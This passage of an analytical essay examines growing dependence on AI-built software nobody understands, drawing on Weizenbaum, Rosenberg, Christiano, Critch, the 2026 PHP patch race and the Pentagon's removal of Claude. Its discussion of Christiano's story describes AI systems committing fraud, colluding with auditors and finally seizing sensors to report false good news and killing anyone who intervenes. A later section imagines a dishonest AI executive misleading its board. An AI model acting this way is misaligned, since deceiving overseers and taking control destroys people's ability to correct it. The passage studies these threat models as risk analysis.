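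Owners also need to estimate how many faults their auditors miss when the auditors agree. They can plant known faults and count how many the auditors find, as Oertel and colleagues did with people. They can also compare two auditors' lists. If the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including ten of the same ones, the second has found half of the first's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 30 in total, and five remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the auditors find faults independently. If both tend to find the easy faults, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

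### Rosenberg on systems that people have to trust

Users who cannot check a system in any of these ways have to trust it or stop using it. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by Weizenbaum, Rosenberg (1980) argued that this ties incomprehensible systems closely to trust. People relied on systems too complicated for anyone to monitor directly. When users cannot understand such a system, Rosenberg wrote, their belief that it is correct "reduces to faith". Checking the output by hand was rarely practical, because it meant doing the work the computer was supposed to save.

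Rosenberg did not think that users had to understand a program's code. MACSYMA, a large program for solving calculus problems, was comprehensible to people who had never seen its inner workings, because they knew the mathematics and could recognise a wrong answer. The systems that worried Rosenberg had no such theory behind them, so anyone who doubted a result could check it only against the program itself. The difference still matters for AI-built systems. An engineer can check a strange-looking amplifier against the laws of physics, but if the rules of a benefits system survive only in its code, an auditor has no separate standard for judging whether a payment is wrong.

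Rosenberg doubted that formal verification would remove the need for trust. One objection was that a complicated verifier that only reported success might add another layer that nobody understood. Small proof checkers have largely resolved that problem. The other objection was that nobody can be certain a specification expresses what its writers meant. That objection still holds, as the example of the customer who collects the same refund twice shows.

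Rosenberg wanted people to ask whether they should rely on a computer for a particular job before they asked how to make it reliable. A firm might reasonably trust an unaudited program to choose the wording of reminder emails, but not to set doses of medicine. That choice becomes harder to make later. Rosenberg observed that users who find a fault that nobody can trace or afford to fix can in principle abandon the system, but too often they depend on it so heavily that they change their own habits to suit the fault.

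## Why dependence on such systems grows

Eight years before Rosenberg's thesis, Weizenbaum tried to explain how people come to depend on systems they can neither understand nor repair. His explanation concerned the systems themselves. Later writers added competition between firms and between states as a cause. The security emergencies of autumn 2026 added a pressure that owners cannot escape by avoiding AI.

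### Weizenbaum's argument, step by step

Weizenbaum had in mind very large programs that teams put together over many years, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam or ran war games at the Pentagon. They rested on no theory that a user could consult. Programmers had strung techniques together until the result worked. He thought that such a system would develop as follows:

1. Its authors leave. By the time the system comes into use, most of the programmers have gone or turned to other work, and no small group understands how it operates.
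2. Its rules become unknown. The system goes on producing decisions, but nobody can state the criteria behind them.
3. Change becomes dangerous. Without a detailed understanding of the system, anyone who modifies it substantially is likely to stop it working altogether.
4. It can only grow. People can still add to the system, even though they cannot safely alter what is already there.
5. People cannot abandon it. Past a certain threshold too many people depend on the system, so one generation hands it to the next, larger each time.

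Weizenbaum didn't explain why people can add to a system that they can't safely change. In the billing program, the reason may be that adding a special case for gift subscriptions leaves the old code alone, while rewriting the payment rules might break it. The special case makes the program harder to understand. It also makes the program harder to give up, because it brings in customers who buy gifts and staff who serve them, and all of them would lose something if the firm switched the program off.

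Weizenbaum worried more about authority than about inconvenience. When his father settled arguments by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author, work out what the author valued, and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had in effect no authors. Nobody was responsible for their output and there was no theory to dispute, so nobody had any basis for challenging it. Policymakers could believe they were still making the decisions when the systems had already determined which questions they asked and which answers they considered.

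### Which of his predictions held

The programmers did leave, as the shortage of people who can support old government systems shows. Systems also kept growing, as Wisconsin's unemployment program did, and some became very hard to abandon. The tax agency's file of business accounts was seven years old when Weizenbaum wrote, and it is still in use.

His claims that large computer systems could not be changed or abandoned were too strong, even for the systems he had in mind. The targeting systems lost their purpose when American bombing in Indochina ended in 1973. He also complained that some large computers had operating systems that nobody liked and nobody could substantially change or remove. A descendant of IBM's OS/360, the best-known such system of that period, still runs on IBM's mainframes, but IBM has changed it profoundly over the decades, and most of the world's computing has moved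 to other operating systems. Twenty-two states also moved their unemployment systems off COBOL. Changing or leaving a large system can still be slow and expensive.

Weizenbaum's prediction about authority is harder to judge, partly because outsiders know little about how the Pentagon used its war games. In civilian life, people and institutions can still be held responsible. A regulator fined TSB for its failed migration, and staff in Wisconsin could overrule the computer when it rejected a claim, because the law gave them a separate standard. But Weizenbaum was right that a system can limit the answers people consider. Congress chose a flat $600 payment in 2020 because the states' programs could not quickly handle the fairer formula policymakers preferred.

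### Christiano's story of an economy judged by results

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote a story in which a whole economy passes Weizenbaum's threshold without anyone doing anything obviously foolish. AI systems first run factories, warehouses and shipping. Then they design new factories and the robots that work in them, while investors rely on forecasts and audits that AI also produces.

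People soon can't evaluate a factory design because they don't know what the robots are doing or which trade-offs the designer made. They judge by results instead, and they see that products sell, investments gain value, and American cities survive simulated wars.

Some of the systems' results turn out to be false. One AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and in a war game the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as corrupted messages make everything look fine. People sensibly respond by penalising AI systems for any fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras and other sensors that corrupting one achieves nothing. These measures work, but AI builds and runs more and more of them, so people rely on even more machinery that they don't understand.

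At this stage people could still shut everything down while experts worked out what the factories did. But no country can safely do this alone, because it would fall behind its rivals militarily, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts of exactly how. Most people also don't much want to stop, because they are getting beautiful new homes and better products.

Warnings gradually lose their value. Some AI auditors always report that a factory is fine. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot show it in a way people understand. When inspectors take a factory apart, they find components they cannot work out the purpose of. In the end the machines seize the sensors, make them permanently report good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

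Christiano did not present the story as his forecast. He wrote that, compared with what he expected, making AI do what people want was somewhat harder in the story, society was more competent, and the outcome was worse, each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile. In the discussion that followed, he said he expected people to have much more time to solve the problems and to make much more progress. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to transformed in about three years, while he guessed this would take between three and thirty years.

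Dependence can grow in the earlier part of the story without AI systems deceiving people on an enormous scale, though the ending requires such deception. Until only a joint shutdown is possible, each decision could look reasonable to the people making it, and most of the machinery could be doing what it appears to do.

### Competition between firms

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, gave competition a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, software that recommends profitable decisions spreads through companies, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind, while those that do increasingly trade with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Regulators who audit these companies learn little. Lawyers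 can't easily show harm, because the companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices.

Critch told three versions of the story. In one, managers automate their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax those rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries must follow or lose influence. Officials asked to shut down the web of automated companies find they would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. All three versions end in human extinction, as machines use up resources such as farmland and drinking water.

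Critch compares this growing dependence to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray soon catches up. Similarly, persuading one company to keep its systems understandable would not change the industry's direction, and the company might not survive to set an example.

Competition could lead firms to stop studying their systems even when the study is worth the money. Suppose a firm spends £1.2 million a year on engineers who study its agents' code, and this prevents a £20 million failure that would otherwise happen about once in ten years. The failures would cost £2 million a year on average, so the study saves the firm £800,000 a year. A rival that skips the study still has a 59% chance of going five years without a failure. During that time it has an extra £1.2 million a year to spend on lower prices, and customers can see those prices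 without being able to tell that it has skipped the study.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole. It predicts that firms that insist on strict human oversight will become uncompetitive and may fail. It also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop paying for human expertise because they expect AI to replace it. A firm that thinks agents will soon maintain its billing program has little reason to spend two years training an engineer to do so. If every firm makes the same choice, there will be few such engineers to hire, and firms will need the agents even if the agents work less well than expected.

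Current evidence supports only part of this. Human review does slow work down, as Chen and Stratton found, but firms still pay for it. Oversight is a handicap only when the work would be about as good without it, and agents in the long-running maintenance tests often broke working code. For now, a firm that removed its reviewers could easily lose more from broken software than it gained from speed. The argument becomes stronger as agents make fewer mistakes, because each reviewer then prevents less damage for the same salary.

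### Competition between states

A government could in principle relieve this pressure on firms by requiring all of them to keep systems that people can maintain, so that none would lose customers by complying. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that states are under the same pressure. A country that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind one that hands more of this work to AI, and early adopters may gain a lasting advantage.

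One part of society may not reliably correct another. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence both laws and public opinion. A government that regulates them may use AI to do it, and officials may then need more AI to review the first system's decisions, which would make the regulator dependent too. Ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, without any plot by the machines.

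In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they leave out what people do when they dislike where things are going. Real societies also push back through protest, political conflict and changes of mind, and people may react to what they expect from AI long before it arrives. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

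Jedlička argues that conflict makes several futures possible, which is a good objection to treating the outcome as settled, but does not show that the better futures are likelier. It is less clear that resistance would produce systems people can maintain. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they might not manage it. A country might, for instance, ban AI from its tax office after a scandal while its banks kept using it. People would also find it easier to organise against a visible disaster than against the gradual loss of people who can explain a program.

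### Patching at the pace of AI

A firm can refuse to let agents write its software, but it can't stop others from using AI to search that software for weaknesses. In October 2026, such searching forced website owners around the world to act within hours.

The flaws were in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites whose server language is known. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the two most important flaws. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that they had gone unnoticed for more than a decade because exploiting them took complex technical work. An attacker could have used them to take control of a server without a password.

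PHP's maintainers and their partners spent about two months preparing fixes, which they released on 21 October. Other website owners had far less time. Attackers can use the announcement of a fix to work out where to look, so the FBI advised anyone who couldn't update immediately to take their website offline. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) describes governments and companies working through the night. Some British and Japanese government services went offline as a precaution, and Finland's government website was still missing some content after it came back.

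Suppose an organisation has 200 websites and an engineer needs two hours to update and test each one. That is 400 hours, or ten weeks for one person. Fifty engineers could do it in a day, and agents might do it overnight. An organisation without fifty spare engineers can leave its websites offline, skip some of the tests, or hand the work to agents. If it uses agents, AI changes 200 systems at once, when the organisation's own staff are least able to study the changes.

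Emergencies like this may become common. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew up from its experience with PHP. Under the plan, a program's maintainers decide who hears about a flaw first. In November, Calif used AI to help find a bug in Java, another widely used language, and American authorities again urged organisations to update.

Hurried patches can cause failures. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) covers a week of technology failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The NSA lost an internal network for classified communications during what it called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the loss to patching after the PHP alert. The patching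 had left some systems unable to restart as expected.

That is the only outage in the group that anyone in authority tied to AI, and only indirectly. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its own outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI agents were not responsible. In an updated version of the report, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) add that someone breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

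People kept up in the October race to repair PHP. Its human maintainers led the work, and Scribner found that many organisations had avoided serious harm as of 22 October. But they had two months' notice, because the first people known to have found the flaws wanted to fix them. PHP is also ordinary software that its maintainers understand. If agents had written a program and nobody had read it, its owner would have to give the repair to an agent or spend the first hours of the emergency finding out how the program works.

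The race also makes it unsafe for owners to freeze an internet-connected program that changes faster than they can study it. Freezing the program gives them time to catch up, but it leaves every existing flaw in place, and AI is getting better at finding those flaws.

### Whether an honest AI manager would warn its board

Christiano was not persuaded by the production web. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, he asked Critch, why wouldn't the automated chief executive tell the board that the companies were heading for an outcome that was terrible for everyone? He argued that such an executive should seek people's help in avoiding it.

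Christiano also thought that competition alone could not explain the outcome in Critch's story. An AI that served its shareholders could automate, trade and invest as fast as any rival, then spend the proceeds on what people wanted. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work to secure them. Christiano believed that protecting human values would reduce efficiency very little, so he concluded that the individual AI systems in the story must already have stopped serving their owners.

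Critch replied that the executive might well warn the board. In Critch's version, regular meetings with the board keep the company's decisions close to what the board wants, but make the company slower than its rivals. The board tells the executive to stop holding the meetings, and insists even after the executive warns that its decisions will drift. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up oversight for speed, but none can arrange it. Critch agreed that looking after people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values could gain a decisive lead early on. Neither of them estimated the size of that lead.

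Christiano and Critch also used the word "aligned" differently. In his questions, Christiano treated an AI as either serving its owners or not, while Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating nearly aligned as fully aligned. If 99.99% of an executive's decisions are what the board would want, a million decisions will include about 100 that are not. How much this matters depends on whether people can find and reverse those 100 decisions. A company can refund an overcharged customer, but it may not be able to undo a merger.

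Programmers already behave somewhat like Critch's boards. The engineer who spoke of a landmine in AI-generated code knew about the danger and still saw no choice but to keep moving. An honest agent could tell a firm that nobody there would be able to maintain the billing program by next year, and the firm might reasonably answer that slowing down would bankrupt it by then. So Christiano's reply works well against dependence that grows because owners don't realise what is happening, but less well against dependence they can see coming. In that case, the best hope may be another participant's suggestion that AI systems which serve their owners well could also help them find ways to cooperate.

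All of this assumes the executive is honest. A dishonest one could hold the same meeting and give an equally clear explanation, and directors who could no longer understand the business would have trouble telling the difference.

### AI that teaches and simplifies

AI can also make systems easier to understand. Claude helped cut the Riemann proof to less than a two-hundredth of its original length within days, and a firm could ask an agent to do the same for its billing program and then teach the engineers how the result works. If agents improve at this as quickly as they improve at building, people's understanding might not fall behind. Weizenbaum's third step would then fail too, because the owners would have a current explanation of the rules whenever they wanted to change them.

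Christiano's story includes excellent AI tutors, and people in it are better educated than ever. They still fall behind because they learn very slowly compared with how fast the automated economy changes. The story assumes this, so it isn't evidence about real tutors, but they would have to overcome the same limit. Explanations that are ten times better won't let a team keep up with a system that changes a hundred times faster, unless the agents also simplify the system or slow the changes.

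Simplifying code requires less trust in AI than most other things it might do for a system's owners. If an agent claims to have replaced a million lines with 50,000 that do the same job, engineers can run both versions on the same cases and then read the shorter one. Teaching engineers about a program requires more trust, because they can check each thing an AI tutor says but will not know to ask about something it left out.

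### Relying on a trustworthy maintainer

People may not need to understand these systems at all. Almost no airline passenger could repair an aircraft, and patients rarely know enough to check a surgeon's work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that someone who buys a coffee relies on many strangers, from farmers to delivery drivers, without supervising any of them. If an AI agent keeps a firm's billing program working for twenty years, charges everyone correctly and adds whatever the firm asks for, it is hard to say what the firm has lost by not understanding the code. The firm may have gained a good deal, because its engineers could spend those years on other work.

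This reply is probably right for many systems, but it depends on the agent being trustworthy. Passengers can trust an aircraft without understanding it because mechanics, inspectors and rival manufacturers do understand it and could expose a dangerous fault. When nobody understands a system, its owners have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a good record.

In Christiano's story, the machines' record is superb until the end because people have trained them to make sure that no trouble is ever reported. One reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't expose the plot and collect the reward. Christiano answered that the plan would have to look harmless to people even after someone had pointed out every catch, for example because it depended on machinery whose behaviour they could not predict. He called this one of the main ways the story was gloomier than his own expectations. He still expected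 events to become incomprehensible in this way eventually, but hoped that AI would have time to solve the problem first. A firm can reasonably rely on its agent while inspectors can still show people what is wrong, but it shouldn't assume that inspectors will always be able to do so.

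## What would happen if AI were withdrawn

Even a trustworthy agent can become unavailable. *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure* (Kaminov, 2026) lists ways a society could lose access to AI, including a provider's decision, war, sanctions, a cyberattack, and shortages of energy or chips. Kaminov suggests asking whether an organisation could keep up its essential work without its best AI for a week, a month or a year, even if more slowly, and still do it safely. The essay is conceptual and reports no data, but Kaminov is right to ask about different lengths of time. A firm whose agents maintain its billing program might notice nothing after a week without them but be in serious trouble after a year.

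### Outages, new suppliers, phase-outs and permanent loss

In a short outage, the firm can usually postpone changes until the AI comes back. The main danger is an emergency before then, such as the program charging customers twice.

When a firm changes AI supplier, the new model has to analyze the billing program from scratch, but the old one also had to do that in every session. The firm may therefore lose less than if an experienced engineer left, although its instructions and checks may suit the old model better.

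A planned phase-out gives the owner time to have the AI agents simplify the code, write down the reasons for their decisions and teach the engineers who will take over. The owner gains little from this time if it keeps adding features until the last day.

If AI were withdrawn everywhere and permanently, people would have to take over all maintenance. This is the hardest case and probably the least likely. No country could safely give up AI while its rivals kept it, and companies already run downloaded models on their own machines. Those models would keep working even if their developers closed.

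A firm could more easily lose access to just the newest models than to all AI, and it could then fall back on an older model it had downloaded. Chen and colleagues found that older models are worse at maintaining code, so this one might struggle with a program that a newer model had written. It could still help people read the code.

### Systems that need AI every day

A program that agents built doesn't necessarily need them to run. The billing program is ordinary code that charges cards without calling a model. If the agents were withdrawn overnight, customers would still be able to pay as usual the next morning.

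Other systems call a model each time they run. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If employees took two minutes to write each summary, Airbnb would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days to replace that model, so it would more likely do without the summaries.

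A firm might not realise how much it depends on an AI agent until the agent stops. The agent might have been restarting the billing program whenever it jammed, or sorting the failed payments each morning. Software from outside suppliers may also contain a model that the firm doesn't know about. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, warns that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

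### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had refused those limits. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already part of military platforms.

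The difficulty of removing Claude depended on how agencies used it. The health department shut off access for all its staff at once, according to FedScoop. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month before the transition could begin. US forces were then using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran. Circlo reported estimates of 12 to 18 months for the whole transition.

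The software company Palantir had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses. According to Fine Day Radio, Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software to use other models. Developers resented losing agents they had customised to process large amounts of data, and some staff deliberately delayed the change.

The move took about seven months, much less than those estimates. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90% of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched "months ago", and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no effect on operations. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) lists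 the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

Michael was defending the government's decision, and Sankar's company benefits when customers want to switch between models, so both had reasons to make the move sound easy. Neither gave measurements of how well the new models did the work. Some problems would also be hard to notice at first. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that people who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers needed checking. Kahn, who studies excessive trust in machines, worried that these users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones.

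The Pentagon also had to carry out the removal without knowing whether it would last. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August ruling that blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic but left the military free to choose another supplier. A month later, a different court sided with the Pentagon (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026).

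Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. But the Pentagon could always get another model. The published accounts mostly concern models that people used in their daily work, and don't describe anyone taking over a large program that Claude had written and nobody had studied.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, while one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If each of the 50 worked ten eight-hour days, the old method took 4,000 hours. If a military lost AI altogether, rather than just replacing Claude with GPT, it would have to find 50 people who know how to do the job.

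### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, the House committees published their report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees warned that removing such models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The report's foreword bases this warning on the earlier removal of telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion scheme to replace that equipment, years after a House committee had called it a threat.

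The foreword says only that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Prokerala reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and gave the committees an estimate of up to six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system.

Both claims could be true, since each replacement might take months and finding every hidden copy across the economy might take years. But both are predictions by people with an interest in the answer. The committees' chairs want companies to stop using Chinese models, and a company that wants to keep one has reason to emphasise how hard it would be to remove.

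The Chinese developers cannot remotely switch off the copies that American companies run on their own servers, so these companies could keep using the old model during a six-month replacement unless the government ordered them to stop sooner. They would also be switching to another model, so DoorDash's estimate and the Pentagon's seven months are poor guides to how long people would need to take over the work themselves.

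### The first day, month and years of a frozen program

Suppose AI agents wrote the billing program's 400,000 lines of code and have maintained them since. Then all AI disappears, leaving four engineers who have read little of the code. They stop all changes to the program until they understand it better.

On the first day without AI, the program runs normally. During the first month, it starts to need small changes. A government changes a sales tax, the digital certificate that proves the website's identity to browsers is about to expire, or somebody publishes a security fix for a library the program uses. Each change might require only a line or two, but the engineers have to find the right line and make sure that nothing else depends on the old value.

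Over the following years, Stripe retires a parameter, the operating system's maker stops fixing security flaws in the version the firm uses, and a server fails after its manufacturer has stopped making that model. Manheim points out in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that old operating systems often can't run on new hardware because they lack the software to control it. The firm could run the old system inside an emulator, a program that imitates the old hardware, but it would also depend on the new operating system that the emulator runs on.

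A system with a stable job and no internet connection, such as an amplifier, faces fewer of these demands.

The demands also depend on who else has lost AI. If only this firm has lost it, attackers can still use AI to search the billing program for weaknesses, and Stripe's agents can keep changing the service the program relies on. If everyone has lost it, new attacks and outside changes should come more slowly, although attackers would still know about any flaws they had already found. But other firms would also be trying to hire the same engineers.

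### How the backlog grows

If the frozen program needs *D* changes a month and people can make *H*, the backlog grows by *D* − *H* each month, or shrinks if *H* is larger than *D*.

Suppose the program needs 12 changes a month. The four engineers each work 150 hours a month, or 600 in total. At first a change takes 75 hours, including 50 spent reading unfamiliar code. They can make 600/75 = 8 changes a month, so the backlog grows by four each month. After a year at that rate, 48 changes are overdue.

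By then the engineers have learned a good deal about the program. If each change now takes only 15 hours of reading, the total per change falls to 40 hours and *H* rises to 15. The backlog then shrinks by three a month and is gone in another 16 months. In practice the engineers would learn gradually, so the backlog would probably peak below 48.

That recovery depends on keeping the engineers. If one leaves at the start, *H* falls from eight to six, and a replacement has to learn the program from the beginning. Mistakes also slow the recovery. If every fourth change breaks something that needs another change, the engineers' eight changes create two more, and the backlog grows by six a month instead of four. Hurried fixes can also clutter the code, as happened to Naur's compiler, and make each later change take longer.

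The firm can raise *H* by simplifying the program, but that takes engineers away from urgent changes. Switching features off is faster. Suppose gift subscriptions and paused accounts account for four of the 12 monthly changes. If the firm stops offering them, *D* falls to eight and the backlog stops growing immediately. The engineers also have less code to understand, though they still have to deal with customers who already paid for gifts.

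A growing backlog is tolerable if most of it can wait. If only three of the 12 monthly changes are urgent, the engineers can make those first and let requests for new reports pile up. The backlog becomes a much more serious problem if the urgent changes alone exceed *H*, or if a single change has a short deadline. Someone who needs 75 hours to make a change can't respond in time to a security alert like the one for PHP.

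### How long people would take to read the code

A large organisation might have 10 million lines of agent-written code when it loses its AI. If a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour, reading all of it once would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

If agents add a million lines of code a month before the withdrawal, people need 5,000 hours a month to read it. At 150 hours a month each, about 33 people would have to read full time, with no time left to change anything. The organisation in Lyu and colleagues' study that expected 15 million lines a month would need 500 readers.

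The rate of 200 lines an hour is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it, so the table shows the results at other rates. The fastest, 720 lines an hour, equals the five seconds per line that earlier examples used for a quick look at the code.

| Lines read per hour | Time to read 10 million lines once | People needed to read a million new lines a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 person-years | 67 |
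| 200 | 28 person-years | 33 |
| 720 | 8 person-years | 9 |

More people could finish the reading sooner, but each would know less of the whole. Twenty-eight people reading for a year would each cover about 360,000 lines. With 280 people, the reading would take just over five weeks, but each would cover only about 36,000 lines, and they would then have to learn from one another how the pieces fit together.

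Reading code is only part of understanding it. A reader can follow every line of two functions without noticing that one relies on the order in which the other lists failed payments. After a year of reading, people will have forgotten much of what they read at the start. They also can't learn from the code why its rules exist, and even good documentation may not be enough, as Naur's compiler showed.

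Engineers can usually repair a system without reading all of it. To change a tax rate, they can search for the current rate, follow the calculations that use it and ignore most of the rest. The figure of 28 person-years is therefore only a rough indication of scale. Maintaining the most important parts might take less time, and understanding the system as its builders would have understood it could take much more.

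### Failures that spread between systems

A firm that loses AI may have trouble with many systems at once. Manheim argues that technological progress tends to make systems more fragile, and hypothesises that if progress continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

If a system needs all *n* of its components, and component *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ* independently of the others, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). For example, a warehouse that needs 20 systems, each down on 1% of days, will have at least one down on 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of days.

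If an operator runs 20 systems that fail independently, failures are frequent but often manageable, because staff can concentrate on the broken system while the other 19 work. If the same AI agents maintain all 20 and are then withdrawn, nothing may break that day, but 20 maintenance backlogs start to grow at once, and the same engineers have to handle them all.

Manheim gives the traditional farm as an example of a sturdier arrangement. It relied on a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and when something went wrong, the farmer could often borrow from neighbours who didn't have the same problem. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote software. Manheim imagines a dairy farm that can't feed its cows because its ordering software is down and nobody knows what supplies it has. Neighbours who use the same software would have the same problem and couldn't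 help.

Buying from several suppliers doesn't always prevent a shared failure. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all got their pigments from one factory. Similarly, a firm might buy software from five companies to spread its risk and find that all five use the same AI model to maintain it.

Failures can also trigger one another. Kaminov notes that people may come to use AI to diagnose faults in electricity and telecommunications networks and to coordinate their repair. But AI needs electricity and a network. If a power company's engineers couldn't restore supply without a model in a data centre that had lost power, a short outage could last much longer.

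Manheim thinks collapse would require three conditions at once. Society would have to depend on complex systems that it couldn't replace with simpler ones. Failures would have to be so rare that, before one happened, people had built systems far more complex than they could maintain or replace. And the failures would have to spread from one system to another or share a cause.

Manheim considers each of these uncertain but plausible. For AI-built systems, a general withdrawal would be the shared cause, since it would affect all of them at once. Failures are not especially rare yet, because agents still break working code often enough to remind owners that they may need people. That could change as agents improve. Kaminov argues that the more dependable AI becomes, the less reason anyone has to pay for alternatives, and this would let systems grow more complex between failures.

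The claim that complex systems have no simpler replacements is more doubtful. Maersk and the Ukrainian electricity companies continued some of their work with much simpler methods, though only for days or months. Manheim is right that people can lose the ability to go back to older methods as they discard old equipment and experienced workers retire. A failure may also come from a fault introduced several versions earlier, in which case restoring the previous version doesn't help.

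Manheim also gives reasons why the trend might not continue. Engineers designed computer networks to be resilient, and formal verification might limit how much one system's failure affects another. The hypothesis also assumes that weaknesses are hard to find in advance, but AI is making some easier to find, as the PHP flaws showed. Withdrawing AI would end that help, but owners would keep any repairs already made.

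### Repairing, rebuilding or abandoning a system

If AI were withdrawn, the owner of a system could repair it, replace it with something simpler or give it up. Repair makes the most sense when a system needs few changes and each affects only a small part of the code. The four engineers can probably keep the billing program's tax rates correct for years without reading all 400,000 lines.

Rebuilding would cost more than it did with Carlini's agents, because people would have to write the new program themselves. Suppose a programmer can produce five lines of finished, tested code an hour and can read 200. Writing a replacement is then faster than reading the old program only if the replacement is less than a fortieth as long. For the billing program, that means under 10,000 lines, or about 2,000 hours of work. That many lines might cover monthly charges and refunds, but probably not gift subscriptions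 and the tax rules of 30 countries as well.

That comparison favors rebuilding too heavily. Engineers can repair the old program without reading all of it, but to replace it they still have to find out how it stores customers' records and which of its rules the law requires. Rebuilding therefore makes the most sense for an owner who can drop most of the program's features.

The owner can abandon a system if people can do without its results, as Airbnb could probably do without summaries of support calls. The owner may also be able to replace the system with another program. The billing firm, for example, could move its customers to a commercial package whose maintainers still understood the code. Such packages would be in great demand after a general withdrawal.

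Whether a simpler replacement is good enough depends partly on how hard it is to make up for its lower efficiency. If the firm with the six-shelf storeroom went back to arranging products by category, its workers would walk about 64% further. The firm could probably manage this by hiring more people or shipping orders more slowly. A phone company could likewise swap an amplifier that nobody could explain for a conventional one, and the main drawback would be higher electricity use.

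The replacement also has to meet the owner's obligations. A benefits system that paid everyone the same amount would be easy to build, but the law usually entitles people to different amounts. In 2020, Congress could choose a simpler formula for unemployment benefits, but an ordinary firm can't rewrite its customers' contracts just because its new billing program doesn't support them.

In some jobs, doing the most urgent tasks is much more useful than doing most of the tasks. A medicine wholesaler reduced to 5% of its normal sales, as Askul was, could still prevent a lot of harm if its staff sent out insulin before cough sweets. They would need to know which medicines patients couldn't wait for, which pharmacies were about to run out, and where to find the medicines in the warehouse.

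## Ways to keep systems maintainable by people

The four engineers who inherited 400,000 lines of billing code would have had an easier first year if their firm had prepared while it still had AI. The agents could have written simpler code and recorded their reasons, and the engineers could have practised working without AI. Such preparation takes time or reduces performance somewhat, and researchers have tested very little of it on AI-written code.

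### A readable rule for Google's data centres

Google's Borg system decides which machine in its data centres runs each job. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if half its processors are idle, so poor placements waste computing power that Google has paid for. Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by trial and error, to look for a better way to choose machines. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains that language models propose programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the most promising ones shape the next proposals. For Borg, the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads.

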